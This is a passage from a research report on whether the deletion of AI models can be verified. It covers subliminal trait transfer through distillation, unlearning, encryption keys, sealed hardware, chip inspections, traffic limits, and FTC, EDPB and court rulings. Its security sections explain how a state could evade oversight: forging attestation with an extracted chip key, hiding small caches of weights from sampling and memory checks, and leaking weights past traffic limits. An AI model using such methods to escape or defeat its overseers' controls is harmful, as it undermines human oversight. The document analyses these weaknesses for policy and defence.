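Early demonstrations involved simple preferences, but skills can pass the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to count letters in a string of words. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and the researchers removed any prompt or answer containing words related to letter counting or spelling. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent accuracy after training on the answers, while a control trained on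 the original model's answers scored 26.6 per cent. When the researchers trained only the attention weights in both models, the student reached 59.8 per cent and the teacher 95.2 per cent.

A skill the student lacked entirely was harder to transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate a small, randomly generated neural network. A student given the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position learned to predict 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with the teacher's 92 per cent. A student given only the teacher's text predicted none of it, although it learned the right answer format. Someone distilling a commercial service that returns only text would be in the second student's position.

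Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained student models with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect was strongest when this set was of intermediate size, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with none.

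Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model for transfer to occur. Dubiński and colleagues found that letter counting did not transfer to a student from another model family, which scored 9.5 per cent compared with 9.3 per cent for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

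Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between different models, as well as in a model whose weights they trained in full. They ran thousands of tests with small models and varied what teacher and student had in common. For each run, they compared the probability that the student named the teacher's favourite animal with the probabilities for control students. These are the results for students trained only on numbers:

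| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

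A shared starting point therefore helps a great deal but is not essential. It mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, where the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Most of the detailed tests used models with only 160 million weights, and the strongest transfers between different models often followed training so long that the student became worse at language in general.

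A search of a student's training data therefore cannot rule out traits inherited from a withdrawn teacher. The risk is greatest when a developer builds both models from the same base, as it might when it distils its own products. In the experiments, students acquired preferences, habits and skills from their teachers, but the experiments did not test whether a memorised document can be transferred the same way.

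### Distilling a model after unlearning

Distillation can also produce a copy that lacks an unwanted ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove its ability in Korean. For comparison, they trained an "oracle", an identical model trained only on the English text.

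Researchers first trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Then they trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster, so its weights had retained something that its outputs no longer showed. A new student trained from random weights to match the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the oracle.

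In practice a developer has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning methods to the bilingual model, then distilled the unlearned model into one with random weights. The new model relearned Korean much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The method also worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. It worked less well when the unlearning was poor, because the unlearned model still showed some of the unwanted skill and had lost more of the skills it was meant to keep.

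Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the weights stay as they are, and with α and β both at 1 the student starts from scratch. A larger α made the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, while filtering requires classifying all of it.

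The evidence is less complete for the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues used a Google model with 2 billion weights, set α to 0.25 and added no noise. The treated model relearned the hazardous material more slowly under seven kinds of attack, but it scored 4.88 per cent lower on a general knowledge test. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training.

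The outcomes differ from those in subliminal learning because the teachers and the students' starting weights were different. The letter-counting teacher still had its skill intact, and its student started from the same base weights. Lee and colleagues' teachers had stopped showing the unwanted skill, and removal was most durable in students that started from random or heavily damaged weights. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that random starting weights may not keep a trait out of the student if the teacher still displays it, particularly when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. With α at 0.25 and no noise, every weight keeps three-quarters of its old value, so the student is still closely related to its teacher. A developer would have to test the student for the removed capability even after a careful distillation.

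This distillation method is meant for removing capabilities. When the goal is to delete a training record, it does not guarantee that the student would meet the retraining standard, because the student learns from a teacher that the record may still influence. It also produces another model, and the developer still has to destroy the old one and all its copies.

### Why copies are easier to bound in an archive

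A records manager might object that archives have the same problem. A memo on a compliant write-once disc may also exist on a backup tape, in somebody's inbox and on paper. The shred operation destroys none of those copies, and no message from the archive can prove that they are gone.

In a well-run archive, someone can list most of the copies. The firm makes backups on purpose and can enter them in its records. The backups have known custodians, such as a department or a storage contractor, whom a court can order to search for copies and account for what they find. Unlisted copies may still exist, but few people have a reason to keep an expired trade confirmation.

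All copies are much more likely to be destroyed when the list of custodians is short. Suppose each custodian has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying their copy, independently of the others. The chance that every copy is gone is 99.6 per cent (0.999⁴) with four copies, 37 per cent with 1,000, and less than one in 20,000 with 10,000. Actual holders of a banned model are likely to be less cooperative, since some of them downloaded it because it was about to disappear.

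There is no complete list of the copies of published weights or of the people who hold them. Download counts do not identify the holders, and people can rename a copy, or compress or fine-tune it so that its hash no longer matches. Distilled models are even harder to list. The provider may have a log of every answer it sent, which would at least show the most a student model could have learned directly from those answers, but in the Claude case the accounts that requested them were fraudulent.

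A closed model whose weights have never left its developer's control is much more like a write-once archive. The developer can keep an inventory of checkpoints, servers, backups and cloud partners for an auditor to examine. The inventory would still depend on employees declaring every copy, unless the developer had kept the weights encrypted from the start, so that a stray copy was useless without the key.

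## Can encryption keys and sealed hardware make the deletion of weights verifiable?

A developer that stores its weights only in encrypted form can delete them by destroying the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups that nobody listed. This method, called cryptographic erasure, is the closest counterpart of Plasmon's shred operation for data with many copies. But a chip has to decrypt a model to run it, and anyone who copies the decrypted weights no longer needs the key. A proof of deletion would have to cover the key and every machine that ever decrypted the weights.

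### Erasing a backup tape by destroying its key

In *A Revocable Backup System*, Boneh and Lipton (1996) wanted to let people delete files from backup tapes. Many institutions backed up their entire file systems every month and kept the tapes forever, sometimes at another site. To remove one file, an operator had to mount the tapes one by one and could easily miss one.

In their system, the computer encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. When the user deletes a file, the computer erases the key, and nobody, including the owner, can read the file again. This leaves the tape unchanged, so an archive could use the same method to delete a record from a true write-once disc, which has no shred command.

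Keys can also enforce a retention period. A user might have the system issue a new key for a document every month and keep only the 12 most recent expired keys. The system then deletes the oldest key each month, so backups more than about a year old become unreadable.

The keys need a backup too, because a disk crash would otherwise make every tape useless. But if an old tape held a readable list of keys, anyone with that tape could recover the data deleted since. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypt the list with a new master key at each backup and destroy the previous master key. With daily backups, a deletion becomes final within 24 hours.

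Someone still has to keep the current master key safe. An operator could write it on paper, or the institution could rely on outside servers that erase their old keys every day. Boneh and Lipton suggest splitting the secret among several servers. If any three of five servers can recover the master key, two can fail without losing data, and two can dishonestly keep their old keys without making a deleted file recoverable.

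Tim May objected on the Cypherpunks mailing list, in a message quoted by Back (1996), that keys are data too, so the method only moves the problem to another set of data. That is true, but the new set is far smaller. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, about a thirty-billionth the size of a terabyte of weights, so a small sealed chip can hold it and a developer can keep the number of copies low. If 1,000 custodians each hold a copy of a file and each is 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that they destroy every copy is 37 per cent. If the copies are encrypted and three equally reliable custodians hold the key, the chance that they destroy every copy of the key is 99.7 per cent. The small size is also a drawback, because a dishonest employee can copy a key onto a scrap of paper.

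In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, Perlman gives the keys to an outside service, called an ephemerizer, that promises to destroy them on time. The service helps decrypt files without seeing their contents, so it can do harm only by keeping a key too long or losing it too soon. Perlman's file system uses several independent services so that customers can still read their files if one service loses its keys. This means no service has to back up its keys and later find and destroy the copies.

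### Conditions for relying on cryptographic erasure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) updated its advice on erasing storage devices in September 2025, when it published the final version of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025). In the draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard accept cryptographic erasure if the owner can meet conditions of three kinds:

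- **Encryption before storage.** The owner must have encrypted all the data before they reached the device. If someone turned encryption on later without first cleaning the device, or if nobody knows, the owner should not rely on this method.
- **No surviving key.** The owner must destroy every copy of the key, including backups and copies deposited with a third party. Many devices encrypt the main key with a second one, and destroying the second key is enough if no other usable copy of the main key exists.
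- **A sound cipher.** Recovering the data takes as much effort as guessing the key or breaking the cipher, whichever is easier.

NIST says the final version allows more types of key and clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys it manages outside the device. According to BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, the final version calls for a strength of at least 128 bits. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

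That figure assumes that nobody finds a shortcut. If a mathematician breaks the cipher in 20 years, anyone who kept an encrypted copy can read it. Boneh and Lipton recommended unusually strong ciphers because tapes stay in storage for so long.

An outsider would also find it hard to check that the key is gone, because the scrambled data on the drive look the same whether or not a key survives. The draft therefore relies on checking how the manufacturer designed the device, and includes a sample statement that a manufacturer might publish. The hypothetical drive in the sample tries to overwrite a damaged spot that holds a key. Even if that overwrite fails, the drive continues with the erasure and reports success if everything else worked. Its owner could not tell from that report whether the damaged spot still held a readable key.

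Some devices can encrypt different parts of their storage with different keys, so an owner can erase one part and keep the rest. A developer could similarly give each checkpoint its own key and destroy the keys one at a time.

### Where the weights exist unencrypted

A model's weights are harder to protect than a backup tape because the tape can stay encrypted until someone needs it, while the weights are decrypted for as long as the model is in use. The following table traces the weights of a new model from training to deletion.

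| Stage | Where unencrypted weights exist | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | In the memory of the training chips, and possibly in the traffic between them | Encrypt every checkpoint before it reaches a disk |
| Storage | Nowhere, if the previous step worked | Keep the key in sealed hardware, away from the files |
| Loading | In the memory of the machine that decrypts them | Release the key only to approved machines |
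| Use | In the memory of every chip that runs the model | Block every route for exporting them |
| Fine-tuning or compression | In memory, including the new version | Encrypt the new version before storing it |
| Deletion | In any chip that is still running the model | Stop the chips and clear their memory, then destroy every copy of the key |

Weights usually start as random numbers, so a thief would gain nothing by copying them then. They become valuable gradually during training, and a checkpoint from the last week may be almost as capable as the finished model. Protecting only the final file would therefore leave earlier versions exposed.

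Weights can easily lose protection when someone makes a new version of them. Boneh and Lipton's system had a similar weakness because it kept its list of protected files separate from the files. When a user moved or copied a protected file, the next backup stored the new file unencrypted. An engineer who compresses a model for a cheaper chip could likewise leave the new version unencrypted.

Destroying the key does not affect chips that have already loaded the weights. They can keep running the model until someone turns them off, and anyone who can read their memory can make a permanent copy of the weights. The developer therefore needs hardware that prevents its own staff from reading the decrypted weights.

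### What sealed hardware could confirm

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program on private data without letting the computer's owner see or alter either. Chip companies sell versions of it as Confidential Computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it could help outsiders check what AI chips are doing.

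The hardware first has to prove what it is running. This is attestation, and a typical exchange has six steps:

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to run.
2. The chip computes hashes of its software and, if the verifier wants to identify the model, of the weights.
3. The verifier sends a random number so that the chip's owner cannot reuse an old answer.
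4. The chip signs the hashes and the number with a private key that its owner cannot read.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected.
6. If everything matches, a key server sends the chip the key to the weights.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using trusted execution environments to check that the model under evaluation has the same code and weights as the one in training or deployment. This would fill a gap in audits of unlearning, because a provider could no longer show an auditor one model and serve customers another. The verifier could also inspect the approved software to make sure it has no function for exporting weights.

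Baker and colleagues propose that each chip sign a certificate for every job it runs and keep a secure count of its certificates, so that the owner could not withhold one unnoticed. For deletion, a chip could certify that it had cleared its memory and erased its key, and the count would reveal any later job. Sion's write-once archive produced similar certificates, but its untrusted main server could read every record. In the chip design, only the sealed chips would handle unencrypted weights.

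Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues also mention a stricter arrangement in which every copy of a model stays encrypted and only chips with the same protections can decrypt it. They say this *might* let a verifier confirm that a model is contained and that all its uses are known.

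### How secure the hardware is

Confidential computing usually protects a cloud customer from the company that runs the servers, and both trust the chip's manufacturer. Verifying deletion is harder because the attacker may be the chip's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and spend months trying to break into it. If the owner is a state, it may also control the factory that made the chip.

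The evidence that Baker and colleagues had collected by early 2025 was discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technology. Leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lacked a separate module used only for security, which several of the experts Baker and colleagues interviewed recommended. The iPhone gives some reason for optimism. Users often broke its protections in the early 2010s, but by 2024 publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

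Baker and colleagues concluded that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with a software update, but others are permanent. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

One compromised chip does more damage here than in most of the checks that Baker and colleagues discuss. A state gains very little computing power by misreporting the work of one chip among thousands. But if its engineers extract one chip's signing key, they can build an impostor that passes attestation, receives the key to the weights and decrypts the whole model. They could also use the signing key to forge that chip's deletion certificate.

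Physical supervision can make up for some of this weakness. Inspectors can seal servers in cases that reveal tampering, watch them with cameras and open a random sample of the servers. Baker and colleagues also propose separate monitoring devices, whose designers could put security first because the devices would not need to be fast. The parties could agree on a simple, open design and take some of the devices apart to check for hidden functions.

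### Deletion between rival states

Suppose two rival states agree to delete a dangerous model, and each wants proof that the other has done so. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, focus mainly on overseeing large-scale training and use, but their methods show how much such a proof could establish.

Each state would first declare its AI data centres and their uses. Inspectors would check the declarations and look for undeclared sites. Both reports recommend tracking the chips themselves, since few factories can make them and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check the location and ownership of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips sold before the agreement would be a problem, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them.

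Inspecting a sample of registered chips works much better against a large hidden stockpile than a small one. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers contain 16. Suppose a state has a million registered chips and has secretly moved 16 to a hidden site. Inspectors who try to locate a random 1 per cent of the chips have about a 15 per cent chance of noticing that any are missing. If the state had moved 1,000 chips, their chance would be over 99.99 per cent. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for months, so 16 chips are far below the level their system is meant to detect.

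A state that only wants to keep the weights for later doesn't need AI chips. Baker and colleagues prefer to track computing power partly because data take up very little space. They cite a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, which could hold the whole model twice.

Inspectors could check the memory of declared machines. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring devices on a cluster's network might fill its memory with data and then check that the cluster can return it. This is essentially a proof of secure erasure. A connection of 100 GB a second could fill the 640 GB in an eight-chip server in less than seven seconds. But they propose the method as a way to check *most* of a cluster's memory. In a cluster of 1,000 such chips, a one-terabyte model would take up only 1.25 per cent of the memory, so a check that covered 98 per cent could miss it entirely. The inspectors would also have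 to include every disk and cut the machines off from outside help.

A shared key would avoid some of these checks. The two states could split the key to a model's weights when training begins, so that the sealed hardware needs a share from each state to decrypt them. Either state could then make the encrypted copies unreadable by destroying its share, without trusting the other's report. This works only if the hardware has never leaked the complete key or the decrypted weights. It would also let each state disable the other's model at any time, perhaps during a war. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern about chips that stop working without a verifier's approval, and suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can disable the chips.

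### Limiting the data that leave a building

Scher and Thiergart see promise in keeping weights inside a closely monitored data centre. Restricting outgoing traffic is one way to slow a leak, though they describe such limits for a different purpose: stopping separate groups of chips from training a large model together. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry the text of the model's answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing equipment, and that inspectors would need physical access but not access to the developer's code.

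The same limit would delay the theft of weights. If a data centre may send out 5 GB a day, a terabyte of weights takes 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 days to leave, even if the thief uses the entire allowance. The delay depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Situation | Time for the weights to leave |
|---|---|
| One site that sends 5 GB a day | 200 days |
| The same site, with the weights compressed to half a terabyte | 100 days |
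| Ten sites with a copy each, sending different parts | 20 days |
| One site that sends 400 GB a day | 2.5 days |
| One site that sends 5 GB a day, where a thief can use only 1 per cent of it unnoticed | 55 years |

An allowance of 5 GB a day covers 1.25 million answers of 1,000 tokens, at four bytes per token. A service that gave 100 million such answers a day would need 400 GB, and a limit that high would offer almost no protection by itself. Inspecting the traffic helps much more than lowering the allowance, as the last row shows, but the inspectors would have to recognise weights disguised as ordinary text.

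Even a low limit only delays a patient thief. Over a model's two years of use, 5 GB a day adds up to more than 3.6 terabytes, and the limit would have to stay below about 1.4 GB a day to keep the total smaller than the weights. Distillation remains possible under any practical limit on answers.

Encrypted backups can defeat a traffic limit. If a copy of the encrypted weights is already stored at another site, a thief needs to send out only the 32-byte key. A developer that relies on such a limit should therefore keep its backups inside the same perimeter or make sure the key can never leave the sealed hardware.

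The perimeter also has to stop people from carrying data out by hand. Baker and colleagues describe the necessary precautions for small, jointly secured computing centres. Guards would keep anyone from leaving with an unauthorised storage device, supervisors would watch the operators, and a shielded room would block radio signals. These precautions would be much more disruptive in a commercial data centre, where technicians regularly replace faulty drives.

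### Starting custody before the first copy

All these methods work only if custody of the weights begins before anyone could have made the first copy. Keys, seals and traffic limits provide evidence only about the time they were working. If an engineer could have copied an unencrypted checkpoint the day before these controls started, perfect records from then on cannot show that the engineer didn't. NIST's draft applies the same principle to a single drive when it rules out cryptographic erasure for data stored before encryption was turned on.

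For a new model, custody should therefore begin when training does. A developer can still encrypt an existing model to prevent future leaks, but destroying the key later will not prove that the model is gone. If the developer has published the weights, encrypting its own copy achieves nothing.

Custody from the start seems feasible. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, usually at a few large sites, and every new training run is another chance to begin custody before any copies exist. Developers already want to protect their weights from theft, and much of the equipment for that would also help with custody. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They also think engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two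 years, then fit it to existing chips.

However, researchers need to work with a model's weights to debug, fine-tune and study it. The weights could be copied out through any tool they use, so a verifier would have to inspect or forbid each one. Large projects have many potential whistleblowers (OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors), but one administrator may be enough to hide a copy. Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that whistleblowers and interviews could reliably detect small-scale use, because few people need to be involved. Rival states would also have to let each other's inspectors and equipment near some of their most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the mechanisms they describe need years of research first.

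A developer and its own government could probably build a useful version of this system for a new closed model now, with inspectors making up for weaknesses in the chips. It would provide strong evidence that nobody had copied the weights carelessly and make deliberate copying risky, but a determined insider might still succeed. Between rival states, present methods are better suited to showing that nobody is running a forbidden model on thousands of chips than to verifying deletion. That may be enough if the danger comes from mass use, such as an automated disinformation campaign, but not if the model could help a few people build a weapon, because they could run it on two servers.

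## What do regulators and courts accept as deletion?

US regulators have ordered companies to destroy AI models since at least 2021, without relying on cryptographic proofs or sealed hardware. In the best-documented case, the regulator asked for a sworn statement that the model had been destroyed. European regulators expect more evidence, but mainly about what a surviving model still contains.

### Orders to destroy models in the United States

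The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law, including the promises companies make about personal data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, which had developed face recognition with photos from users of its storage app, Ever. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the FTC requires companies to delete algorithms too because a model is a product of its training data, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained from them. The FTC had already included algorithms in a 2019 deletion order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data on Facebook users.

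Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to destroy its face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from pictures of faces), unless the user had expressly agreed to them. It also had 90 days to destroy every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information, which included their photos.

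Machine unlearning would not have satisfied the last requirement, because a model that had unlearned the photos would still have been developed with them. The order is therefore severe, since the company also loses whatever the model learned from lawful data, but the FTC doesn't have to judge how much of the photos' influence remains in an altered model. The wording is less clear about distillation. If Everalbum had trained a new model on the old one's answers to other photographs, the FTC could have argued that users' photos had contributed to it indirectly, and the company could have replied that it had not used them to train the new model.

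Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury for each of the three deletions. It also had to file a sworn compliance report after a year, keep all records needed to show that it had complied, and produce them within ten days of a request. FTC staff could interview willing employees and pose as customers. The order runs for at least 20 years, and each violation can lead to civil penalties.

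The order does not require any technical check, such as a search of the company's disks or an examination of its remaining models. It does not define "delete or destroy", so an ordinary delete command might have been enough. It also does not specifically require Everalbum to record each model's hash before destroying it. An investigator could have used the hashes to recognise an exact copy later. Like the signed commitments that Hao and colleagues proposed, the sworn statement mainly increases the penalty for getting caught.

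The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies had to destroy data they had collected without proper notice to parents and parental consent, unless they later obtained that consent. They also had to destroy any models developed with children's data from the app. The FTC again set a 90-day deadline for destroying the models, and it required a sworn statement (*FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*, 2022).

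For the data, the companies had to provide a more detailed statement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), it had to describe how they had notified parents, give the number of accounts notified and confirm that they had destroyed the data from accounts without consent. An investigator could check that number against the companies' account records, which a bare claim of deletion would not allow. The order also bars the companies from keeping a child's data for more than a year after the child last uses the app (FTC, 2022).

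In December 2023 the FTC proposed an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, according to HIPAA Journal. Contacting third parties can help remove copies only where Rite Aid knew who had received the data.

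The FTC also required an annual certification from Rite Aid's chief executive and independent assessments, which its announcement says cover the company's information security programme. Rite Aid's history is a reason to be cautious about relying on certification. The FTC alleged that the company had violated a 2010 order and had carried out many security assessments of its suppliers orally, without keeping supporting documents.

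The legal basis for these orders is open to debate. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that one of the FTC's main powers does not allow it to make companies hand over past profits. Many people call model destruction "algorithmic disgorgement", which makes it sound like the remedy the court rejected. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend replies that the name is wrong, because destroying a model restricts a company's future conduct and recovers no money, so the FTC can still order it.

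### The FTC's retreat since 2025

The FTC has recently become less willing to use this remedy. In July 2025 the White House told it to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as the agency's first action under the directive. In principle, the FTC could also reconsider its orders to destroy models.

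At a conference in March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that deleting data and algorithms is seen as one of "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, point to two settlements that required no deletion. One was a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy. The other was with the dating site OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, and was published on the day Meador spoke.

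In the OkCupid case, the face recognition company Clarifai nevertheless reported that it had deleted any models trained on OkCupid users' photos. OkCupid, whose founders had invested in Clarifai, had given it nearly three million of these photos in 2014 without telling the users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion of the photos to the FTC on 7 April 2026 and told a congresswoman's office about the models nine days later. Clarifai also told the office that it had not shared the data with third parties.

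The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. The company did not say how long it had used the models, and it is unknown whether licensed copies or models derived from them still exist. After 12 years, even a truthful statement about Clarifai's own servers could not show whether they do.

### The right to erasure in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data if one of six grounds applies, for example that the organisation no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The organisation can refuse under five exceptions, including legal duties to keep the data, archiving in the public interest and the defence of legal claims.

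Many organisations have trouble applying these rules even to ordinary databases. In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, rated overall compliance as "average" in *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Organisations struggled to set retention periods and to delete data from backups, and some used weak anonymisation techniques instead of deleting the data. The EDPB is considering guidance on how quickly organisations must erase a backup.

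Whether the GDPR applies to an AI model also depends on anonymisation, because the law does not cover anonymous information. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by Ireland's data protection authority, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's weights, even if the developer never intended the model to reveal them. A model designed to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

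For other models, two probabilities must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
2. the probability that someone could obtain the data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

Both depend on the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, considering cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only employees can use. Because the test applies to each person whose data may have been memorised, a low average level of memorisation is not enough. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most books but nearly all of a few, and a model could memorise people's data just as unevenly.

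The EDPB expects authorities to examine how the developer chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how often and how well it tested the model. The tests could include membership inference and attempts to extract training data. Passing them is evidence only that the model resists those particular attacks. A "mere assertion" of anonymity is not enough. If the developer's evidence does not allow an authority to confirm that its measures were effective, the authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. This puts more of the burden of proof on the developer than Everalbum's order did, since the FTC would have had to show that a sworn statement was false.

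A model can meet the retraining standard and fail the EDPB's test, or the reverse. A model retrained without one of many news reports of a person's arrest meets the retraining standard for that report, but could easily fail the EDPB's test because it still describes the arrest. An unlearned model that keeps a statistical trace nobody could realistically turn into personal data would fail a strict version of the retraining standard, but might count as anonymous under the EDPB's test. The retraining standard is more precise, but the EDPB's test is closer to what most people want from erasure.

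If a developer has trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the authority may consider the cost and whether retraining would solve the problem. The opinion describes evidence of anonymity in detail but has no similar list for showing that a company has erased a model.

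It may also let a developer keep the benefit of unlawful training, which the FTC's orders were designed to prevent. If a developer trains on personal data unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use, though authorities can still punish the original processing.

### Whether weights contain copies

Copyright law raises the similar question of whether a model's weights contain a copy of a song or photograph. If they do, deleting the training file does not delete every copy the company holds. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions on this question within days of each other.

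The Munich case concerned lyrics by nine German songwriters. GEMA, the society that manages their rights, argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and, as CMS summarises the claim, reproduced them in response to simple prompts. On 11 November the Munich I Regional Court largely agreed. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that two versions of ChatGPT, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. The court considered it irrelevant that the models stored the lyrics as probability values, because people could retrieve them.

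The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI could perhaps meet the second requirement by running its models in another country, without deleting anything. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court accepted that training data are hard to remove from a model, and suggests output filters, licences or retraining for future versions. A filter would stop users from seeing the lyrics, but the unchanged weights would, by the court's reasoning, still contain a copy.

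The same chamber went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, an AI music company. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that the court told Suno to stop storing six musical works "as parameters or other data structures" in its model. Suno must also stop using the works for training in the United States and stop offering that model in Germany. This comes close to ordering machine unlearning. Suno could face a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach.

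GEMA could show a breach by getting the model to reproduce one of the works, but it would have no similar way to confirm that Suno had removed them, especially if Suno stopped offering the model in Germany.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* describes that appeal as still pending after the Suno judgment. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that the Suno judgment is not yet enforceable.

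In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court held that the model was not an "infringing copy" under British law because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the Munich ruling as taking "a sharply different path".

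The two rulings conflict, but less than they seem to. Getty mainly argued that making the model involved copying its photographs, while GEMA showed the court lyrics that the models had produced. A British court with similar evidence of memorisation might have ruled differently on the memorised works. Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025.

### Pirated books and the models trained on books

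US copyright law gives courts a clear power to order the destruction of infringing copies, but the largest settlement over AI training so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, did not require Anthropic to destroy its models. A group of authors had sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over its use of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training on the books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

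Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with any copies made from those files. The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy or retrain a model. The settlement also left authors free to sue over text that Claude produces.

The judge had treated the library as unlawful but the training as lawful, so the settlement required deleting the library but not the models trained on it.

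### When the law requires a company to keep data

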